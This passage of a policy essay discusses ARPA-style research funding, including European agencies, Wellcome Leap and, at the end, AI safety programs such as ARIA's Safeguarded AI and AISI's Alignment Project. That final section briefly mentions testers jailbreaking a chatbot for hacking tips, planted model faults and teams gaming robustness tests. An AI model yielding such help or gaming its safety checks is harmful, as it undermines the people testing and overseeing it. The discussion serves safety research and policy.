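ARIA asks its candidates to plan for programs of £50 million, so the promised £800 million would pay for 16. Jones thought a program of laboratory research could be run on £20 million to £30 million over five years, which would allow between 27 and 40. A country with a fifth of that budget could afford only three programs at £50 million each, and one bad appointment could spoil a third of its work.

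Some programs can't be scaled down for a smaller country. DARPA's work on artificial arms cost more than $100 million (about £77 million). DARPA now spends $100 million in little more than a week, but the same sum is nearly a tenth of the British agency's promised budget for five years. A small agency can choose fields where research is cheap, such as software or mathematics, but the countries that most want an ARPA often want it for energy or manufacturing. The agency can also concentrate on a few subjects. Mansfield and Owen recommended two to four, chosen by the science minister. Their proposal would leave more money for each subject, but it would also take one of the most important decisions away from the people the agency hires for their judgment.

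### What if the benefits go abroad?

Companies elsewhere may commercialize what European agencies invent, a problem Reinhardt calls "awkward." The United States keeps much of the value of DARPA's inventions because it is so big. A Dutch inventor is more likely to find investors, suppliers and customers in another country.

Suppose a program costs €50 million and would produce benefits worth €200 million worldwide, after allowing for the chance of failure. A large country that keeps 40% of the benefits should fund it, because its €80 million share exceeds the cost. But a small country that keeps 10% would gain only €20 million and should not fund the program, even though the worldwide benefits are four times the cost.

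| Who pays | Cost to each country | Benefit to each country | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country alone (keeps 40%) | €50 million | €80 million | Yes |
| Small country alone (keeps 10%) | €50 million | €20 million | No |
| Five small countries together (10% each) | €10 million | €20 million | Yes |

The answer depends heavily on what a government counts as a benefit. American companies made most of the money from penicillin, but it also cured British patients. If a government counts only the profits and jobs created at home, it will underestimate what its citizens gain from inventions that companies develop abroad. For a technology like advanced materials, though, jobs may be most of what a government hopes to gain. King, who chaired Britain's national institute for advanced materials, expected other countries to exploit much of its excellent work because Britain lacks the companies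 to supply and process the materials.

Government efforts to keep inventions at home work badly if the government won't also pay to develop them. Willetts described British innovators whom some officials had forbidden to sell their technology abroad because it was too valuable, while others refused to fund it because nobody could know whether it was valuable.

### One European agency or many?

Supporters of a joint European agency argue that pooling money would let it make bets that no single country could afford. The example of the five small countries supports this argument, but each of the five would do even better by staying out if the others paid, since it would still receive €20 million in benefits. Reinhardt similarly worries that governments won't try agencies of their own because they expect the European Union to "take care of it."

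He would prefer many national agencies, because nobody knows which design will work best in Europe. Pooling programs in one agency doesn't by itself produce more breakthroughs, since fifty equally good programs have the same chance of producing a great success whether one agency runs them all or five agencies run ten each. Five agencies can also try five designs. If each design had an even chance of being good, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was.

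If European countries each ran their own agency, it would be hard to tell which design worked best. With ten programs each, even the well-designed agencies would probably have no great success to show for many years, and governments might copy whichever agency had been lucky. Separate agencies also have to compete for the same few program managers. A sensible compromise is for countries to keep their own agencies and share the cost of individual programs that are too expensive for one of them. They would lose some independence on the shared programs but could still experiment with the rest.

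#### The newest proposals

Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion have called for more agencies like DARPA in Europe. The European Innovation Council, which mostly gives grants to companies and buys stakes in them, is piloting what it calls ARPA-style challenges in 2026. According to Science|Business, the council's program managers are weak and sometimes have to oversee hundreds of projects.

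Judging by ARPA-E's staff numbers and the projects it starts each year, each of its program directors oversees about 18 projects. A manager with 200 projects would have to hold more than three reviews every working day to review each project quarterly, which is too many for anyone to manage the research actively. To copy the ARPA model in much more than name, the council will have to give the managers of its new challenges far fewer projects and the power to change or end them.

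The Netherlands is planning its own agency, and Dutch officials have consulted Reinhardt about it. His first advice to Europeans is "Don't try to copy the American thing." A Dutch agency would probably have money for only a few programs at a time, so before starting one it would have more reason than DARPA to ask whether any company in the country could make the product and whether a neighboring government would share the cost.

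## Can foundations and private funders use the model?

A charity that wants to help patients anywhere can count all the benefits of a research program, while a small country has reason to turn down a good program if most of the benefits would go abroad. The charity can also ignore civil-service rules, pay researchers in any country and keep going after an election, and no legislature can cut its budget. But it has no armed forces or hospitals to buy what it develops, it usually has less money than a government, and nobody elected the people who choose its goals.

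The closest private copy of DARPA is Wellcome Leap, an American nonprofit that the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, set up in 2020. Regina Dugan, who still runs it, and Kaigham Gabriel, its chief operating officer until 2023, had both led DARPA under President Obama. In *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs*, Dugan and Gabriel (2022) argue that philanthropy should pay for this kind of work because governments struggle to act globally and companies can't afford health research with no clear financial return.

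Dugan and Gabriel's main example comes from their time at DARPA. In 2010 program manager Dan Wattendorf proposed using mRNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, to shorten vaccine development. Many scientists said there was no evidence it would work. Dugan and Gabriel approved the program anyway, and it included Moderna, then a start-up with a handful of staff. Ten years later Moderna was making a COVID-19 vaccine from mRNA.

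This is a good argument for trusting program managers, but a weaker one for philanthropy. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, a pair of responses to the essay, a former Sun Microsystems and Google executive pointed out that the US government had also promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses from Pfizer and Moderna. The executive admired Wellcome Leap, but asked what would replace Pentagon purchases for other ARPAs.

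### How Wellcome Leap works

Wellcome Leap's program directors have most of the powers of a DARPA program manager, including the power to select teams without a panel's ranking. Leap uses contracts instead of grants, so it can pay for a year's work and then decide whether to fund two more. Most programs last three years and have budgets of $45 million to $60 million, about twice what ARPA-E spent on GRIDS, its grid storage program.

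Leap's main innovation is in contracting, which Dugan and Gabriel considered the biggest obstacle to speed. They asked universities and companies around the world to sign a standard agreement before there was a project to fund. According to R&D World, the agreement settles who owns inventions and what researchers may publish, so only the work and its cost remain to be negotiated. Twenty-one organizations signed within a year, and more than 170 have signed by now. Others can still apply, but they sign only if Leap selects them.

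Applicants get 30 days to send a short abstract, and Leap responds within two weeks. Applicants then have 30 days to write a full proposal, and Leap decides 30 days later. The whole process takes at most 104 days, close to the "under 100 days" that Dugan and Gabriel report for getting research started. They say that other funders can take more than a year. Saving nine months matters a good deal in a three-year program, though it doesn't shorten the clinical trials that may follow.

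A government could copy the standard agreement, at least for its own universities, but it would have more trouble copying Leap's international reach. Leap's first call drew 164 abstracts from 21 countries, and Leap now has projects in 36 countries.

### What has it produced?

Leap's stillbirth program, In Utero, has come closest to practical use. Launched in 2022 with $50 million, it set out to halve stillbirths by detecting complications earlier. Leap reports that a blood test as early as the twelfth week of pregnancy could predict with more than 80% accuracy several conditions that lead to stillbirth.

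That may be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a condition affects 5% of pregnancies, and a test gives the right answer for 80% of the women who will develop it and 80% of those who won't. Among 1,000 women, the test would correctly identify 40 of the 50 who will develop the condition, but it would give false alarms to 190 others. Only 17% of the women with a positive result would develop it. The test could still be worth using if the next step were a cheap scan, but not if it were a risky treatment.

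In January 2026 Leap announced a partnership with Medicines360, a nonprofit women's health company, to turn the blood test and a method of imaging the eye into products. Neither had regulatory approval, and the partners were looking for more funders. According to Wellcome Leap's *UZIMA* (2026), the Gates Foundation and Leap will contribute $50 million each to a new program that will test and spread the most promising tools, starting in sub-Saharan Africa. The research cost $50 million, and the first three years of getting it into use will cost twice that. The new program takes over In Utero's original goal of halving stillbirth rates, and aims to show within a decade that some countries can do it.

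Another Wellcome Leap program, Q4Bio, had a much clearer test. It began in 2023 to find out whether quantum computers could solve problems in biology that ordinary computers can't. Leap provided $40 million for research and up to $10 million in prizes. A team could win $5 million by beating the best conventional methods, or $2 million by running its application on a quantum computer with more than 50 qubits, the basic units of such a machine, and showing how the application could eventually beat those methods. In April 2026 Leap announced that one of the six finalists had won $2 million, for work on a light-activated cancer drug, and that none had won the $5 million grand prize.

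Q4Bio is a good example of how an ARPA should handle failure. Leap defined success in advance and kept most of the prize money when most of the teams fell short. Q4Bio's program director, Shihan Sajeed, said the program had also clarified where quantum computing cannot help. But Leap is less open about other programs. It lists six as completed on its website, including one to build a kidney that would free patients from dialysis, without stating whether they met their goals.

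Leap has also funded smaller projects outside its main programs. In one, a Caltech laboratory used monkeys to test a vaccine against a range of coronaviruses. The laboratory's head, Pamela Bjorkman, estimated that Leap's money and help had cut the work from two years to six months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, then offered up to $30 million for the first human trials. The coalition's offer is better evidence than Bjorkman's estimate, which appeared in a Leap press release, because the coalition was committing its own money.

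Inside Philanthropy's *Why One of the Largest Health Funders Launched a Spinoff Research Organization* concluded in 2022 that nobody yet knew whether Leap would produce breakthroughs better or faster than ordinary research, and this is still unknown. Wellcome will consider Leap a success if by 2030 it has produced "a small number of breakthroughs" that change a field, take five to ten years instead of 20, and attract further funding or development. Whether they attract further funding or development is easy to check, but the comparison with 20 years depends on a guess about what would have happened without Leap.

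### Depending on one donor

Wellcome Leap doesn't have to win over Congress every year, but it does need to keep Wellcome's support. The table shows its income and spending, as reported in the tax filings in ProPublica's *Wellcome Leap Inc*.

| Fiscal year ending in September | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $307.1 million | $1.3 million |
| 2021 | $0.5 million | $14.4 million |
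| 2022 | $333.2 million | $87.2 million |
| 2023 | $2.4 million | $158.6 million |
| 2024 | None | $155.8 million |

Over 99% of the contributions to Leap arrived in two years. This gave it more security than ARPA-E has ever had, because it could promise researchers three years of funding with money already in the bank. But by September 2024 it had $239 million left, enough for about 18 months at its current rate of spending.

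Wellcome had already agreed to provide another £466 million over the six years to November 2030, or about £78 million a year, according to 360Giving's *Wellcome Leap Inc. Additional Funding to Main Award*. Wellcome's reported spending on Leap fell by a third, from £132 million in 2023/24 to £89 million the next year. Over the same period, the charity's total spending rose from £1.5 billion to £1.9 billion, according to *Wellcome's top grantees in fiscal year 2024-2025* (Si, 2026). Some of Leap's early programs were ending, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that Wellcome has lost interest. But if Wellcome does lose interest, Leap has no legislators or voters to appeal to.

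Leap has begun to find donors other than Wellcome. Besides the Gates Foundation, it has a $100 million partnership with Pivotal, Melinda French Gates's group of organizations, which will pay for two programs on women's health. This makes Leap less dependent on Wellcome, but it also means donors are choosing the field before a program director has explored it. DARPA's leaders also steer their program managers, but a Leap director may have to persuade a donor as well as a boss.

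The organization also depends heavily on Dugan. Leap named succession as one of its key risks in its application for the 2024 award. DARPA regularly replaces its managers and leaders, even those people want to keep, while a private organization can keep its founder for as long as its board likes.

### Who holds a private ARPA to account?

Wellcome lists Leap as a subsidiary, so the organization that judges Leap's success also owns it. Public tax filings list Dugan's pay, which was $790,408 in fiscal year 2024, but not which programs worked. By contrast, the National Academies have evaluated ARPA-E twice, and ARPA-E has given researchers access to its internal records.

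Leap's supporters could reply that this freedom is the reason to use private money. An MIT lecturer who specializes in DARPA wrote, in response to Dugan and Gabriel's essay, that governments have trouble with failure because they are spending taxpayers' money. A private funder can back an unpopular idea without having to defend it in a hearing. The public still has some stake in Leap's work, because donations to it are tax-deductible and its researchers work largely in universities and hospitals that governments help fund.

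A private ARPA has less excuse than a government one for keeping its failures quiet. Leap doesn't have to defend its budget every year, and Wellcome has said that it won't achieve all of its goals. Leap could set aside 1% of each $50 million program, or $500,000, for an independent evaluation and publish the result, which would make it more open than DARPA.

### Speculative Technologies and AERDF

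Before he founded Speculative Technologies, Benjamin Reinhardt proposed a private ARPA, part company and part nonprofit, for technologies that need too much research for a start-up and too much engineering for a university. Its program managers would identify exactly what was holding a technology back, form precise hypotheses about how to overcome it, and coordinate outside researchers to test them. He modeled it on DARPA rather than on corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs because he thought those laboratories had depended on conditions that would be hard to recreate.

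Speculative Technologies has kept the program manager but moved away from other parts of the plan. Many of the people it trains through Brains will need outside funding to run a program. Training them is still a sensible use of a small budget, because a manager who goes on to ARIA or ARPA-H may control far more money than Speculative Technologies could raise. Reinhardt also wants his own laboratory because independent research firms are now scarce. This moves him partway back toward the kind of organization he had decided not to copy.

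He had predicted that the most concrete parts of his proposal were the most likely to be wrong, so the change doesn't reflect very badly on him. But it suggests that a private ARPA needs more than good managers and a willing donor. When too few groups can do the research, DARPA can sometimes offer a contract large enough to attract an established company. A small nonprofit has to find people who already want to do the work, or hire its own researchers.

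Donors have also paid for an ARPA in education. President Obama proposed a public one, and by 2022 the House of Representatives had provided funding for a national center on similar lines. The Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Walton Family Foundation didn't wait for Congress and supported the Advanced Education Research and Development Fund (AERDF), a nonprofit launched in 2021. AERDF expects its program directors to share more of the work of defining problems and designing solutions with teachers, students and families. Teachers, students and families can tell a director what a classroom needs, much as officers tell DARPA's managers what the armed services need. But they don't usually make the purchases, which in the United States are mostly up to about 13,000 separate school districts.

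### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization is a temporary nonprofit whose full-time staff build a particular tool, dataset or technology. Its head manages those staff, whereas an ARPA program manager coordinates teams that work for others. In their Issues in Science and Technology essay, Paschkewitz and Patt misapply the term to Speculative Technologies.

An essay published by the Good Science Project compares these organizations with contract research firms such as Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which built the ARPANET. The table also includes Wellcome Leap's programs.

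| | Who does the research | Money needed at the start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-style program at Wellcome Leap | Teams at many outside organizations | Usually $45–60 million | Needs good outside teams |
| Focused research organization | Its own staff | Often $20–100 million | Hard to raise so much at once |
| Contract research firm | Its own staff, for several clients | Often about a tenth as much as a focused research organization | Has to keep winning contracts |

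Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations, has launched ten. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, the money came from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and more than 30 other philanthropists. One of the organizations aims to make mapping the brain 100 times cheaper. The British government has funded another, Bind Research, so governments use the model too.

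A donor who already knows what to build should probably choose a focused research organization. If the goal is a cheaper way to map the brain, 25 people in one building can work on it without needing a manager to coordinate five universities. An ARPA program makes more sense when there are several rival approaches and nobody knows which will work, because a manager can drop failed approaches much more easily than an organization can drop half its staff. An ARPA program could also hire a focused research organization or a contract firm to do some of its research. ARIA has partnered with Convergent Research and with Amodo Design, a contract firm.

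### Is a small program worth it?

Most foundations have much less to spend than Wellcome. The MIT lecturer who responded to Dugan and Gabriel thought raising enough money could be a problem for philanthropy, but noted that ARPA-E had made important progress with a tenth of DARPA's budget. Foundations can also pool their money, as several technology billionaires did during the pandemic through Fast Grants. A modest program can help a whole field if it pays for something researchers can share. The former technology executive gave the example of MOSIS, through which DARPA gave academics and start-ups access to chip manufacturing they couldn't have afforded alone.

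How much a small program adds depends on what others already spend. A $50 million program lasting three years provides about $17 million a year. That would increase funding by 83% in a field that otherwise gets $20 million a year, but by less than 1% in one that gets $2 billion, where the best ideas probably have funding already. Leap has some reason to think women's health is closer to the first case. It cites an estimate that only 1% of global health research funding in 2020 went to non-cancer conditions specific to women.

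However, a field may be neglected because nobody expects to make money from it, in which case few companies will be waiting to take over when the program ends. Almost half of the world's stillbirths occur in sub-Saharan Africa, where many health systems can't pay much for a new test. A foundation's research money therefore often achieves the most in fields where the foundation will also have to pay for the work that follows.

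A foundation can plan for this by finding a buyer, or at least a second funder, before the research begins. Leap is doing some of this by inviting health ministers to help shape its new stillbirth program, but that comes four years after In Utero started, and the first country has yet to be announced.

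## What follows for institutions that fund AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by doing things nobody intended. A large part of it is alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines this in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the study of how to build AI that follows people's intentions, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. AI safety research could benefit people everywhere but has few obvious buyers, so outside the AI companies it depends largely on governments and foundations. Most of these funders give grants, but ARIA is trying the ARPA model.

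### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Its original goal was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in places such as power grids with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 plan for the program, that the hope was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that enforce such guarantees.

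Nine teams studied possible uses. One wanted AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Britain's grid. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the lack of safety guarantees had kept the industry from adopting this kind of AI.

ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning, and had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It canceled the competition for the money in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's manager, says that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought commercial models would soon do much of the work the £18 million was meant to fund, and that he would probably reject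 all the proposals. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

ARIA later also canceled the next round of work on energy and other physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

This is a good example of active project management, because Dalrymple saw that part of his plan was out of date and stopped it before ARIA had spent most of the money. But the program's purpose has also changed, from making the use of AI itself safe to mostly proving that software is secure. The two goals overlap, since AI is making hacking easier and one of the new projects is about containing AI agents. Still, proving that a firewall is secure doesn't show whether the AI behind it will do what its users want.

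#### How the proofs work

In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a program may do, then prove mathematically that the code obeys the specification. A small proof checker confirms every step, so a proof can be trusted even if an unreliable AI found it. DARPA tried formal verification in its HACMS program under Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA. The verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

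The obstacle is the amount of labor verification takes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this labor, but its performance is uneven. On one large benchmark, language models wrote code that passed verification for 82% of the tasks in Dafny but only 27% in Lean, both languages used for verified programming.

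By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Under the funding call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying something, and then an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it. In the last week the teams review the attacks and agree on a new target with ARIA. The first projects were due to start in September, so it is too early to judge them. The earlier work ARIA highlights is mostly groundwork, such as mathematical models of drug supply chains by a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

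### Grants for many ideas at once

AISI's Alignment Project spreads its money more widely. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. With £27 million available, that comes to about £450,000 each.

| | Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Provably secure software | Progress in alignment generally |
| Choice of projects | ARIA, looking for ambitious targets and a route to use | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
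| Usual size | £2.5–3.5 million per team | £50,000 to £1 million |
| After the award | New target every eight weeks, with ARIA's approval | Advice from AISI's researchers |

Large philanthropic funders also rely on calls for proposals. In *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences offered either up to $1 million or from $1 million to more than $5 million for projects lasting one to three years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to spend about $40 million through a call for technical safety research, according to Granted AI. Work with its technical safety team also includes finding neglected projects and pitching them to people who could do them, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. This resembles the first half of a program manager's job.

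Grants don't guarantee researchers steadier support than an ARPA does. AISI planned a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely this year. Coefficient Giving decided to wind down its forecasting fund less than three weeks after closing a call for proposals on AI and forecasting. It still reviewed the applications, but expected to fund fewer than it had announced (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*).

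### Which parts of the field suit an ARPA?

The ARPA model works only where goals are measurable, the technology is young and there are obstacles between research and use. Nearly all of AI safety is young, so the other two conditions matter more in deciding which safety research suits the model.

Verification has clear measures, such as the cost of proving a thousand lines of code and the number of successful attacks afterward. A program could also set numerical targets for robustness, the ability of a system's safeguards to withstand attack. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A program could aim to raise that to 60 hours for testers with the same skills and tools.

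Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. A funder could test interpretability tools by planting known faults in some models and asking teams to find them. The target might be to detect 90% of the faulty models while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the others. But a tool that easily finds planted faults might miss those that arise naturally.

Research on what AI should aim for doesn't suit an ARPA nearly as well. Ammann's plan includes work on how people with conflicting preferences could agree on acceptable risks. A manager can measure how many people took part and how many agreed, but they could all agree on a bad answer. This research may be essential, since somebody has to decide what a mathematical proof of safety should prove, but quarterly milestones would probably push it toward easier questions.

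Developers already have reason to make their products reliable enough to sell, so they may solve reliability problems before an ARPA program does. A public funder can add more where a developer would bear the cost of a safety measure but other people would get most of the benefit.

### Who would use the results?

AI safety has several possible customers, but none resembles the Pentagon.

| Customer | What it could require or buy | Main difficulty |
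|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Tools that find and fix faults | They choose which tools to adopt |
| Operators of power and water systems | Software with proven security | They may not know how to judge a proof |
| Government institutes | Better tests of AI models | They depend on access to the models |
| Regulators | Evidence that a system is safe | They need legal powers and expert staff |
| Auditors | Standard tests they can repeat | Somebody has to pay them and let them in |
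| Insurers | Testing as a condition of coverage | They have few past losses to price from |

AISI comes closest to an expert customer. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It reports these gaps to the developers, which try to fix them. Through this work, AISI gets a good idea of which tools are missing and could tell an ARPA what to build.

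But AISI has little power over developers, who give it access to new models under voluntary agreements. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. The minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including a new Google model. An ARPA program that planned to try its tools on the newest models could lose access to them halfway through.

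The American institute is an even weaker customer. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing research.

Regulators can create demand by asking for evidence. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A law like this gives developers a reason to want a good test, but it may also lead them to choose the cheapest one a regulator will accept. If the evidence is a proof, regulators also have to be sure that it applies to the exact version of the system they are assessing. Ammann lists this among the questions her program still has to answer.

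Governments could also support safety research through what they buy. Britain has a £180 million scheme to act as an early customer for British AI companies, and the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two winners in December. One will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and the other will try to make the government's computing cheaper. Neither contract is mainly for safety research, but in a future round the government could ask for software that an independent red team has failed to break. ARIA's teams could then sell such software to a buyer that needed it.

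### What AI progress does to an 18-month design

Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. AISI reached a similar figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Length here means the time a skilled person would need. ARPA-E sometimes takes 18 months to design a program, during which the length would grow by a factor of

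2^(18 ÷ 4) ≈ 23

If AI could complete one-hour tasks when the design began, it would be completing 23-hour tasks by the time the first money went out. That figure would be much lower under a slower trend, such as an earlier AISI estimate, reported by Computer Weekly, that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months.

| Time passed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every eight months |
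|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 4.8 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 23 times |

Neither trend has to continue. Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure, and METR, the research group behind the best-known estimates, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that completes tasks 23 times as long isn't necessarily 23 times as useful or as dangerous.

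Even the slower trend would spoil a fixed plan. ARIA addresses this by working in eight-week cycles and choosing targets shortly before the work begins. Its managers can also define targets relative to other AI. A target of verifying 10,000 lines in a month might be ambitious when a manager sets it and trivial a year later, but halving the time the best commercial model needs would stay difficult.

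The subject a funder chooses matters more than how fast it handles the paperwork. Dalrymple's £18 million would have paid for skills that commercial models were about to acquire anyway, whereas better models should make a proof-checking toolkit more useful. A funder can ask whether the results of each proposal would still be worth having if AI improved much faster than expected.

Some research may take too long to be useful. In January 2026 Dalrymple said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage (Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*). If he is right, a funder should favor defenses that work within a year or two. But if AI progress slows, a funder that had funded only those defenses would have neglected research that takes ten years.

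### Finding managers the public will trust

The people best able to run an AI safety program can usually earn far more at an AI developer, but government bodies have still hired some of them. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the head of its red team joined instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. AISI offers its staff early access to the most advanced models and work that can lead developers to change their products. A government can easily waste such advantages. The American institute hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

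Conflicts of interest are also harder to handle in a small field. ARPA-E can pass a proposal to another program director, but an agency with a single AI safety manager may have nobody else who understands the work. It would need to arrange for an outside expert before the first application arrives.

ARIA's experience with its chair shows that formal safeguards against conflicts of interest may not be enough. Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 and planned to keep chairing ARIA, which pays to use Anthropic's software. The government had reviewed the arrangement, and Clifford was to stay out of any decision where the two roles might conflict. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, following objections from the chair of a parliamentary committee.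 Nobody has accused him of anything improper, but an agency can lose public trust even without misconduct, and one that gives its managers a lot of discretion needs the public to trust its judgment.

The Alignment Project has a similar problem with its donors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. There is no sign that they influenced the choice of projects, and developers ought to help pay for this research. But a project that might embarrass a donor needs at least as good a chance of funding as any other, and the easiest way to show that it has one is to keep donors out of the selection and publish the selection rules.

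### Meeting the target without improving safety

A proof only shows that a program obeys its specification. If the specification requires a firewall to block unauthorized traffic but lists the wrong authorized users, the firewall can be useless even though the proof is correct. ARIA hired a red team partly for this reason.

Its call also leaves out attacks that begin with phishing, a compromised supplier or a badly configured system. Proofs might prevent the other attacks, which account for an estimated 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even if proofs prevented all of them, well over half of the total cost would remain, and attackers might put more effort into the methods that still worked.

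Robustness targets are easier to cheat, because a team that knows which attacks the testers will use can block only those. The tests should therefore be secret, change often and come from people who gain nothing if the system passes. ARIA planned to spend 10% to 15% of its £20 million call (£2–3 million) on the red team, compared with about a quarter of the budget for independent testing at IARPA. Nobody knows the right share, but there is a good argument for a high one in AI safety, because an untested safeguard can persuade people to use a system they would otherwise have avoided.

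### Helping developers build stronger AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. ARIA will release its toolkit openly, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use it to train their next models in formal reasoning. He calls this a win-win, because those models would be better at proving that software is safe. A proof checker also gives a more reliable training signal than ordinary tests, since a model can't satisfy it with code that works only in the cases the tests cover.

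But someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast will see this as a drawback, because formal reasoning is useful for much more than security, and a public safety program would be giving developers free training material. ARIA's release changes little if companies were about to build similar tools anyway, but otherwise it may speed up both safer software and more powerful AI.

ARIA could estimate this by asking, before each release, how much a developer would pay for the tool and what else the developer would use it for. Keeping the tools secret would also deny them to the small companies and public bodies that most need secure software.

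### When should a funder use something else?

Small grants make more sense when nobody knows which direction is right. The Alignment Project's £27 million could have paid for about nine teams at £3 million each instead of 60 grants. If each grant has a 2% chance of opening up an important new line of research, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Nine large projects would each need about a 12.5% chance to do as well. Concentrating the money could be worth it for software that takes a full team to build, but six times the money probably wouldn't make a mathematician with a new idea about alignment six times as likely to succeed.

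The grants have gone to a wide range of people. One project brings in economists from Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behavior. A program manager with a background in computer science might never have thought to call them.

Prizes suit problems where a funder can recognize a good answer but can't guess who will find it. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a program of nearly £50 million on how AI agents can deal with one another securely, combines grants with open competitions and a prize pool of several million pounds. A focused research organization is better for a tool that takes a permanent team several years to build. Governments also need institutes like AISI with their own staff, because testing models before release requires trusted people who can start as soon as a model is ready.

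### Design choices

A funder that chooses the ARPA model has some evidence to guide it, though nearly all of it comes from other fields. In the table, "supported" means a study or a well-documented case provides some evidence, and "conjectural" means the reasoning is plausible but nobody has tested it.

| Design choice | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Let the manager overrule reviewers' scores | ARPA-E's low-scoring projects had similar early results to the rest | Supported |
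| Give the manager control of the money and keep routine work elsewhere | HSARPA did neither in its early years and did little high-risk research | Supported, by one agency |
| Find a likely user before starting | Demand was one of the main factors in transition in GAO's sample of ten DARPA programs | Supported, by a small sample |
| Give researchers freedom where the goal is unclear | Hughes investigators produced more high-impact papers than scientists with fixed aims | Supported, in the life sciences |
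| Reset targets every few months | AI may overtake a fixed plan, as it did at ARIA | Conjectural |
| Spend 15% to 25% of the budget on independent attackers | ARIA and IARPA both pay for outside testing, but nobody has compared different shares | Conjectural |
| Avoid work that developers will soon do anyway | ARIA canceled its £18 million competition for this reason | Conjectural |
| Line up a second expert to handle conflicts | ARPA-E does this with other directors, but a small agency may have none | Conjectural |
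| Estimate the effect on AI capabilities before releasing a tool | Developers may gain more from it than defenders do | Conjectural |

ARIA could soon provide evidence on resetting targets frequently. A team that started in September 2026 can complete about eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027. If ARIA publishes each target, what the red team broke, and why the next target changed, other funders can see whether the teams took on harder problems as AI improved or settled for ones they knew they could solve.
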